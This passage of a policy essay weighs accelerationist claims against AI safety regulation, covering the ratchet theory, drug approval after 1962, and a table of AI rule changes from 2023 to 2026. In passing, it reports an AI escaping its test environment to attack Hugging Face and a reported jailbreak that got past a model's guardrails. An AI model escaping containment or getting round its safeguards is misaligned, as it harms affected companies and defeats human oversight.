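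In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for the means to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their letter used some of the language of the enabler claim, including the phrase "to realize AI's potential". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed it, then explained how his views differed from its tone. He guessed that there was something like a 40 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. He signed mainly to avoid a catastrophe and considered AI's potential secondary.

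Thomas's comment supports part of the charge, because it shows that a letter can appeal to AI's benefits while some of its signatories care much more about something else. But he endorsed the letter as written and published his disagreement with its emphasis, along with a list of what he would do with the extra time. As is normal for a joint letter, more than a thousand people agreed on a request for different reasons.

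Other signatories do want fast progress. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would leave AI advancing "much faster than even today's rate". He expects AI to start building AI, which could otherwise make progress many times faster still. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. A limit well above today's pace is a safety measure to people who expect that kind of speedup, but a large sacrifice to accelerationists who want it.

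### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

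The same people and organisations had backed much milder laws. The institute, Hinton and Bengio all supported SB 1047 in 2024, and Hinton and Bengio endorsed New York's RAISE Act in 2025. So the same speakers made both a bold demand and a modest one, which most examples of the charge don't show.

Hinton and Bengio were open about wanting to prohibit superintelligence while they supported New York's RAISE Act. They publicly signed the Statement in October, when the bill was still waiting for Governor Hochul's signature. In 2024 they had joined a letter describing SB 1047 as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, which implied that they wanted more. The two demands are also compatible, since someone who would ban superintelligence still has a reason to want safety plans for the weaker systems that remain legal.

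The charge would be stronger against an organisation that signed the Statement and then told legislators that none of its policies would slow AI. That assurance would be false, because the prohibition would slow the most advanced research. An accuser has to find somebody who gave that assurance, and pointing to the two signatures is not enough.

### Groups that want a halt and say so

Some safety groups do not argue that safety helps progress. MIRI has said since 2024 that it wants to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, asks for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safe. These groups see faster frontier progress as the danger,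 so they would consider a policy that sped it up a failure.

Others have been just as open. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts in 2022, lists what slowing might involve. Funders could give less money to AI, researchers could move from riskier to safer work, or everyone could halt some kinds of work until they were confident it was safe. In 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out ways for the government to make American companies slow down, and claimed that the government could already do so with almost no preparation.

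These people also criticise Amodei in public. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) called the November essay a step in the right direction, but Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

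If Amodei's moderate proposals were secretly meant to halt AI, people who want a halt would have less reason to attack them. A suspicious accelerationist could answer that radicals help moderates by making them look reasonable, whether or not they intend to. But that effect doesn't require deception, and it would equally help accelerationists whose allies want no rules at all.

### Why opponents may still discount the modest claim

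It would be unfair to call Daniela Amodei a hypocrite because Soares wants a shutdown. She says that customers prefer safe products, and he says that the products may kill everyone. This is an ordinary disagreement within a coalition, not evidence that either of them is lying.

A legislator can still reasonably discount what moderates tell her about the future. Suppose she guesses that 30 of every 100 people lobbying for a transparency bill would also like a halt. All 100 tell her that the bill is modest and will help the industry. The 30 may well be honest, since the bill is modest. But because everyone gives the same assurance, she can't use it to work out who wants a halt or what any of them will ask for next.

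She would learn more if a moderate said something that a supporter of a halt would not say. Amodei did so when he called a pause undesirable, and Lifland, Häggström and Casar attacked him for it. But she can take only limited comfort from this, because he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 and thought it was necessary in 2026. He also says that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His opposition to a halt is therefore based on present evidence, and both opponents and supporters of a halt should take his condition for stopping seriously.

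Doubts about safety advocates' motives are relevant to predicting what their coalition will do, but they don't change the effects of a bill. For example, a requirement to publish a safety plan costs a developer the same whether its sponsor agrees with Andreessen or Yudkowsky.

### The "national framework"

Opponents of state AI laws often say that they want a national framework. That position is easy to defend, because few people would argue for fifty conflicting rulebooks for one technology. In 2025, however, many of them supported the ten-year freeze on state laws, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Their bolder position was that nobody should regulate AI for a decade. thezvi calls that kind of preemption "absurd", and Amodei says that he publicly fought it.

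The White House comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It backed the freeze, which the Senate rejected. Trump's December 2025 executive order was called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", but it set up the legal challenges to state laws immediately and left the framework for later. The same administration had made both claims, and after a defeat it went back to attacking state laws under the more popular name.

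Accelerationists can defend themselves in the same way as Amodei. The order told officials, including Sacks, to draft a federal proposal, and only Congress could have passed the new duties that a full framework would need. The administration also openly wanted light regulation. Opponents of state laws also differ in what they want. Andreessen objects to most AI rules on principle, while a company selling software in every state may sincerely want one set of rules.

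Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, made the moderate case at a Washington event in December 2026. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wanted a harmonised national approach and warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. The association's members include Google, Meta and Amazon, whose lobbyists had pressed senators to keep the freeze.

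Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggested on the same panel that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. His proposal is a useful test of sincerity. A company that cares only about uniformity should accept one federal rule as strict as the strictest state's, so a company that objects is objecting to the strictness. A similar test for safety advocates is whether they would still want a delay if testers could establish overnight that a model was safe. Amodei's argument in September implies that he would not, since he values the time for the work it allows.

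## The argument that precaution expands once admitted

Accelerationists who make this argument can grant that a first safety law would build trust and speed up adoption, and that its advocates sincerely want a modest rule. They object that officials will keep adding to it until the later rules do more harm than the first did good. People who think precaution works like a ratchet, moving in only one direction, have several different explanations for why it does.

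### Crises that enlarge government

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis it raised taxes, spent more and took on new powers. Afterwards it gave up much of the increase, but never all. Econlib finds the same pattern in surveillance after the 11 September 2001 attacks and in the Dodd-Frank Act.

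The ratchet is the lasting growth in spending beyond what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose spending of 100 would have risen to 110 over five years of peace. If a war pushes it to 180 and it then settles at 130, the war accounts for 20 of the extra 30. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, tried to separate ratchets from ordinary growth using figures going back to 1800. Ratchets seemed to follow the Civil War, the Depression and both world wars. After he controlled for war-related spending and for the similarity between each year's budget and the last, he could clearly identify only those of the First World War and the Depression.

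Higgs thinks economists who test his theory on budgets have misread it. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he says the more important legacies are institutions and beliefs. Ambitious Americans who served in government during the Second World War, for example, took their contacts and attitudes back to law firms and universities. This claim is plausible, but much harder to test than one about budgets.

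His theory predicts that AI rules would grow suddenly after a disaster. This is awkward for accelerationists, because a safety measure that prevented the disaster would also prevent that growth in rules. Raimondo relied on similar reasoning when she said that safety work lowers the risk of burdensome regulation later.

### Agencies, dependent firms and elastic words

Rules might also grow without a crisis. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their agencies' budgets because their pay, prestige and influence tend to rise with the budget. By this reasoning, an AI testing office that had finished checking models for biological weapons risks would look for something else to test. The political scientist James Q. Wilson replied that many agencies turn down new tasks that would bring them blame or conflict.

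For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration said that it had no general authority over cigarettes, but in 1996 it claimed that authority. The law counted as a drug any article, other than food, that its maker intended to affect the body's structure or functions, and the agency argued that nicotine met this definition. The Supreme Court rejected the claim five to four in 2000, but Congress gave the agency power over tobacco in 2009.

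The meaning of "safety" is easier to broaden than that of "drug". It can cover engineered viruses, a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager, biased hiring software or false claims about an election. A law that lists the risks it covers, as Anthropic's AEGIS draft does, leaves an agency less room to add others.

In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock explained why companies can come to depend on a rule even if it no longer makes them rich. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, so that each licence earns an extra $10,000 a year. If investors expect a 10 per cent return, a licence will sell for about $100,000. The buyer makes only an ordinary return on that price, but would lose the $100,000 if the city lifted the limit. The buyer will therefore fight to keep the limit. Firms that sell compulsory AI audits would have a similar reason to oppose repealing the audit requirement.

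### Blame for harm and blame for delay

An official who approves new AI models can make the mistake of approving one that does serious harm or blocking one that would have been harmless and useful. The public will hear about the victims of a harmful model, but the people who would have gained from a blocked one usually never learn what they missed.

Suppose a regulator gets 100 units of blame for approving a harmful model and 1 unit for blocking a good one. If a model has a probability *p* of being harmful, her expected blame is 100*p* if she approves it and 1 − *p* if she blocks it. She will block it whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose society loses 100 from a harmful model and 20 from going without a good one. Society should block a model only when 100*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), so when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

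Her decisions are therefore wrong for every model whose chance of harm is between 1 and 17 per cent. If she has 100 models that each have a 5 per cent chance of harm, releasing them all would do society about 500 units of harm, because five would turn out badly. Blocking them all would lose society 1,900 units of benefit. She blocks them anyway, because that brings her 95 units of blame instead of 500.

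These numbers assume that society's loss is no larger than the blame. Society might lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, but an official can lose her job only once, so suppose her blame stays at 100. Society should then block any model with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of harm, so her 1 per cent threshold is too lax. Lopsided blame makes regulators too cautious about ordinary harms, but they may still be too lax about the disasters that safety advocates fear most.

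There is some evidence of the asymmetry. David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s. Schmidt said that Congress had held too many hearings criticising drug approvals to count, but that he couldn't find one in the agency's whole history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

Officials also hear from the companies they regulate. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that industry put a thousand times more pressure on the FDA than consumer groups did. A developer whose model is stuck in review knows what the delay is costing, and the largest AI developers have plenty of lobbyists to complain about it. If their complaints raised the blame for blocking a good model from 1 to 20, the official's threshold would match society's.

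### What happened to drug approval after 1962

Accelerationists usually cite drug regulation as historical evidence. Before 1962, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period. The 1962 drug amendments required companies to prove that a new drug also worked, gave the FDA control over testing on people, and removed the time limit.

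The law passed much as Higgs's theory would predict. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating expensive drugs of doubtful value when news broke that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although doctors had given it to about 20,000 Americans as an experimental drug. The scare over a disaster abroad still helped pass Kefauver's rules on effectiveness, which weakens Raimondo's hope that avoiding a disaster will keep regulation light.

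In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman reported that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, he used data from earlier years to fit an equation that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the amendments.

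Losing those drugs would not matter much if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, sales of a typical new drug would have dropped as doctors learned better, and he found little sign of that. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. His article left out the law's effects on safety, which he covered in a longer study.

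At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his case rested partly on drugs that companies had never developed. Officials are rarely blamed for the absence of such drugs because nobody can name them.

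Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, raised a better objection, which was that Peltzman's method attributes every change after 1962 to the law. Chemists may have run out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. They proposed Britain as a comparison because British firms worked with the same science and had lived through the same scandal, but faced lighter rules until 1971. New drugs became scarcer in Britain too, though partly because fewer were arriving from America.

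Grabowski and his co-authors also reran an earlier model by the economist Martin Baily, who had blamed both regulation and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. When they added five more years of data, his measure of exhaustion was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of regulation remained. The law probably did reduce innovation, but Peltzman's estimate should be read as an upper limit.

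His study measures the cost of one law but doesn't show that the law's demands kept growing. Seidman gives figures on that growth from the drug company Parke-Davis. Its application for one drug in 1938 ran to 27 pages, and one in 1958 ran to 430 under the same Act. After the 1962 amendments, an application for a contraceptive took 12,370 pages, and one for an anaesthetic in 1968 took about 72,000. These were different kinds of drugs, and some of the extra pages must have contained useful science, but most of the growth happened without a new Act of Congress.

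The FDA has also become less restrictive at times. According to Seidman, one suspicious official helped to hold up every new heart drug between 1968 and 1972, until managers recognised the problem and removed bottlenecks. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economic study, found that easier market entry for makers of generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices, and that the fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. The agency approved thalidomide itself in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.

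### Wildavsky, Sunstein and Thierer on precaution

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that too much precaution makes people less safe. He criticised "trial without error", the demand that nobody try something until they know it is harmless. He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things, so banning trials also prevents learning. He also thought wealth protects people, because richer societies can afford better medicine and sturdier buildings. He generally preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, to spending heavily on preventing predicted harms.

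Wildavsky preferred trial and error but made an exception for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. Safety advocates would add dangers that nobody can recover from. Trial and error works well for a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice, but it would be a poor way to learn whether an AI can design a pandemic virus. Testing a model in a closed environment is a compromise between trial and error and precaution, because researchers can let it make mistakes they expect to recover from.

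The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that if the precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids everything, including doing nothing. Delaying a drug may kill the patients who needed it, and approving it may kill others. Likewise, a government may delay a cancer treatment by holding back an AI model, or help a terrorist by releasing it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

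Sunstein's objection also counts against Andreessen, who describes deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented as a form of murder but doesn't count deaths that a released AI might cause. Sunstein wanted governments to weigh costs and benefits, not to leave risks alone, and he defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Accelerationists can cite him against a rule that developers must prove all AI harmless, but his argument gives them less help against a law limited to the worst outcomes.

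Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Dickinson quotes his description of the alternative, a "precautionary mindset" in which "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios" guides policy. Rules based on hypothetical harms might keep growing because worried legislators can always imagine another disaster, even without further evidence.

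Thierer's default requires someone to judge when the case for harm is compelling. Before July 2026, he could have said that an AI escaping its test environment and attacking another company was hypothetical. The attack on Hugging Face ended that argument for this kind of harm, but it did not show that extinction is likely.

### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The body would test frontier models for safety and security. Fortune (2026) reported that leading AI companies would pay for it, and that independent experts and people from the open-source community would sit on its board. According to Bloomberg, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, would supervise it.

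Sacks attacked the self-regulation plan on the *All-In* podcast in August. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the word "self" "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that approves models before release. He said the plan was "a repackaging of what Dario has always wanted", an FDA for AI now called an FAA, after the agency that certifies aircraft. He said both agencies take years to approve new products, and models would wait in a queue as drivers do at the DMV. In June he had told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

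He has a point about the relabelling, since in 2023 Amodei had asked for compulsory tests before release, and in June he proposed the FAA as a model. But companies spend much of the time it takes to bring a drug to market on their own trials in patients, whereas an AI model can be tested in weeks. The length of the queue would therefore depend mostly on how many models had to be tested.

A simple queueing formula gives the delay. If an average of *a* models arrive at random each month and testers can handle *m* a month on average, a model spends about 1/(*m* − *a*) months waiting and being tested. With room for 12 models a month and 9 arriving, that is about ten days. If officials widen the definition of a frontier model so that 11.5 arrive, it becomes two months, so a 28 per cent increase in the number of models makes the delay six times as long. Sacks's fear of a queue is reasonable if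 the agency's remit grows faster than its staff, but much less so if it tests only a handful of the most powerful models.

In November, after Democrats won the midterms, David Sacks predicted a longer series of steps. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that he expected Congress to create a federal department of AI, which would have to approve every frontier model and whose officials would then demand changes to deal with "disinformation and misinformation". The early steps have support. Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could block releases.

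The claim that regulation would spread from dangerous capabilities to political speech has much less support. The bills and plans described alongside Sacks's prediction concern testing, liability and shutdown powers, and courts would probably find a licensing rule about political opinions unconstitutional. Sacks could answer that an official who can delay a release doesn't need formal power over its content, because a company in a hurry may do what the official wants without being ordered to. That is a good reason for the law to specify the grounds on which an official can refuse a release.

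He may not always have thought the slide was inevitable. StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, an automated summary of a July episode, lists five conditions he set for a self-regulatory body to avoid capture. The White House also moved in both directions. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July, as PYMNTS reported in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), two months after reports that the administration planned to vet models before release.

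### When a slippery slope is a real argument

Slippery-slope arguments have a bad reputation because people often don't explain how one step would lead to the next. In "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh showed that some slopes are real and described how they work. One step can make the next cheaper. For example, a city that installs cameras to catch speeding drivers can later add face recognition at little extra cost. Similarly, an AI company that already hosts government testers to check its models for biological weapons risks could add tests for political bias more cheaply.

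To use such an argument against a law, a critic needs to estimate how likely the bad outcome is both with the law and without it. Suppose the bad outcome is a censorship regime that would do 1,000 units of harm to society, and the testing law has a benefit of 30. If the law raises the chance of censorship from 4 to 6 per cent, it adds 20 units of expected harm and is still worth having. If it raises the chance to 10 per cent, it adds 60, and legislators should reject it. Sacks gives a version of the probability with the law but leaves out the probability without it. That probability may not be small, because a country with no AI law could pass a sweeping one in a panic after a disaster.

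The ratchet argument would be weaker if legislators narrowed comparable rules about as often as they widened them, or if places that refused the first rule ended up with the same later ones. Rules that expand after new evidence of danger are also weak support for it, because a regulator who adds a test after discovering a new hazard may just be responding to what it learned.

The best-known American reversals are in transport. Congress voted in 1978 to end federal control of airline fares and routes, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. In 1980 Congress loosened control of trucking over the objections of many trucking companies, which then had to write off licences they had paid for. So Tullock's trap can be escaped. But the rules Congress relaxed had restricted competition, and it left the safety rules for aircraft and trucks in place. These reversals are therefore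 only partial evidence about precaution.

Genetic engineering is a closer parallel. In the mid-1970s scientists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for them. As the work continued without the feared accidents, the institutes relaxed the guidelines, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most of the experiments. Nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite example, came under tighter rules instead. Precautions seem easier to relax when scientists can run many small experiments and see that nothing goes wrong.

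Opponents of deregulation also make slippery slope arguments. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to the SANDBOX Act, which its supporters present as a way to promote AI innovation. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that the bill would create a mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Anyone who accepts Sacks's argument without asking how one step would lead to the next would have to accept this one by the same standard.

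### Designing rules that can shrink

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Supporters of an outdated rule then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas otherwise they need only block its repeal, which American institutions make easy. Congress attached sunset clauses to some of the surveillance powers it granted in 2001 and renewed them repeatedly, which fits Higgs's argument, but two of them lapsed in 2020. Useful rules can lapse in the same way, and companies may put off investing in compliance that might soon be unnecessary.

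An indexed threshold moves with the technology. A law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest known model. If the largest model used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and it would rise to 10^27 once the largest model used 10^28. The law would keep covering the leading developers without gradually covering everyone else. Dangerous models would still escape scrutiny as they fell behind, so a legislator worried about biological weapons might keep a separate test for that capability.

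A deadline limits delay directly. Under the pre-1962 drug law, a drug was approved automatically unless an official acted to stop it in time. Automatic approval could be dangerous for frontier AI, because opponents of the agency could cut its staff and let every model through unexamined. Congress adopted a milder arrangement for drugs in 1992, in which companies pay fees that fund more reviewers and the FDA commits to target dates, but no drug is approved automatically. Review times fell from about two years to about one during the 1990s. The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would need a cap on extensions to work as a deadline.

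Deadlines don't change whom the public blames. Congress could require an AI regulator to publish each year how many models it held back, for how long, and what testers later concluded about them. The reports would show when harmless models had waited for months, and a committee could hold the kind of hearing Schmidt said he had never seen.

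## Whether AI safety rules have expanded since 2023

If precaution works like a ratchet, governments should have added to their AI safety rules since they began writing them in late 2023, and seldom cut them back. They have now passed, vetoed, postponed, revoked and revived enough rules for a first test, though three years is a short time to judge a theory that Higgs based on a century of wars and depressions.

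### A count of the changes

The table lists official acts from October 2023 to early December 2026. An act is an expansion if it put a new binding duty on companies that build or use AI, or widened an existing one. It is a contraction if it removed, narrowed or postponed such a duty, or used federal power to stop states from imposing one. It is a change of purpose if it gave a public body or programme a different job without altering what companies must do.

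Each measure is compared with the law on the day before, so a veto doesn't count as a change. Bills that have not passed are discussed later. The EU's Omnibus has two rows because its delays and its bans concern unrelated subjects.

| Date | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 makes developers of the largest models report training runs and test results | Expansion |
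| May 2024 | Colorado passes a law against discrimination by AI systems | Expansion |
| Aug 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Expansion |
| Sep 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | Not counted |
| Jan 2025 | President Trump revokes Order 14110 | Contraction |
| Feb 2025 | UK renames its AI Safety Institute | Change of purpose |
| Jun 2025 | US renames its AI Safety Institute | Change of purpose |
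| Jul 2025 | Senate rejects a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Not counted |
| Aug 2025 | Colorado postpones its law | Contraction |
| Sep 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Expansion |
| Dec 2025 | Trump's Order 14365 turns federal lawyers and funding against state AI laws | Contraction |
| Dec 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Expansion |
| Spring 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act | Contraction |
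| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its law with a lighter one | Contraction |
| 2 Jun 2026 | Trump's Order 14409 sets up voluntary review of frontier models | Change of purpose |
| 12 Jun 2026 | Commerce Department requires a licence for Anthropic's newest models | Expansion |
| 30 Jun 2026 | Commerce Department lifts that requirement | Contraction |
| Jul 2026 | EU Omnibus postpones the rules for high-risk systems | Contraction |
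| Jul 2026 | EU Omnibus bans AI tools for making sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | Expansion |
| 2026 | Connecticut enacts SB 5, a broad AI law | Expansion |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315, on frontier models | Expansion |
| Sep 2026 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on the outside bodies and auditors that assess AI | Expansion |

The count is ten expansions, seven contractions and three changes of purpose. The last row is the least certain of the ten expansions because SB 813 and AB 1405 are mainly about assessors, not developers. Without it, the count would be nine expansions to seven contractions.

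The table covers laws on the most capable models and a few broad AI statutes that companies fought. It leaves out most state laws, which cover subjects such as deepfakes and workplace surveillance. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, the trade group Schruers heads, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A complete list would contain many more expansions, most of them small and few about catastrophic risk.

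### Two presidents and three orders

Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. It required developers training models above 10^26 operations to tell the government their plans and safety test results. The Commerce Department drafted a rule for regular reports but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, without the vote in Congress that repealing a statute would have required.

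Within seventeen months Trump had signed a review scheme of his own. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws had alarmed his advisers, and in May they were considering a system of government clearance before release. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. A draft that leaked on 22 May would have given the government 90 days for review. PPC Land quotes a consultant as saying that Trump put off signing it after the industry and Sacks objected.

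The White House's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the window to 30 days and made it voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government access before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance.

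Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had dismantled, according to Fortune (2026). PPC Land agrees that the two schemes have the same logic, since both let officials see powerful models before the public does. The table still codes the new order as a change of purpose because it invites companies to cooperate, whereas the earlier scheme required them to report. The public can't easily judge the new scheme. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models so that Congress could see it before legislating (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

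### Second attempts in California and New York

California's second attempt at an AI safety law was smaller than its first, whereas the ratchet theory predicts that each step will be larger than the one before. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their 2025 report favoured transparency and outside checks. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It kept the duty to write safety plans but left out SB 1047's yearly audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

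New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule no other American state had adopted. Governor Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace the prohibition with disclosure duties. The amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so under a stricter coding they might count as two changes, one loosening the rules and one expanding them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

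Illinois then joined them with SB 315. The rules have expanded because legislators in one state borrowed from another. None of the three states has added a major duty to its own frontier law since enacting it.

### Delays in Colorado and Europe

In May 2024, Colorado governor Jared Polis signed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination when AI helped decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. He had reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They postponed it to the end of June, and on 14 May he signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices, so no company ever had to comply with the original. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

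The Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. It entered into force six days before the rules were due to apply to uses such as hiring software, and moved that date from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The new bans on abusive imagery apply from December 2026. The delay affects much more of the Act than the bans do, but the EU did not repeal the duties it postponed.

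### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Neither institute could order a company to do anything. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech.

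The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, complaining that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center continued to test models with companies' consent. A draft House bill of June 2026 would have established it by statute and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

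Niskanen's theory that officials enlarge their agencies fits the survival of both institutes, but it does not predict that they would cover fewer subjects within two years of their creation. A government hostile to the word "safety" found it easier to rename its testing office than to close it, and a year later it had a use for the office.

### Washington against the states

Congress has tried at least twice to override state AI laws by attaching a clause to a larger bill. The Senate removed a ten-year freeze on such laws from one bill in July 2025, and a second attempt, in the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

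On 11 December 2025, Trump bypassed Congress with an order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those laws, but the department had not done so by May, according to National Law Review. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law already displaces statutes like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

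These efforts have not yet produced a court ruling against a state AI law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law before the state rewrote it. The suits may have made legislators act faster, although Polis had wanted changes since 2024. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 despite the order and the technology industry's request for a veto.

### Eighteen days in June

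On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department required a licence for Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees, and cited national security without giving details. The company says it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

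Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a public version with extra guardrails. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around the guardrails that would give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic answered that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single source for another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The Commerce Department had not published its letter, so outsiders could not tell which concern had led to the export control.

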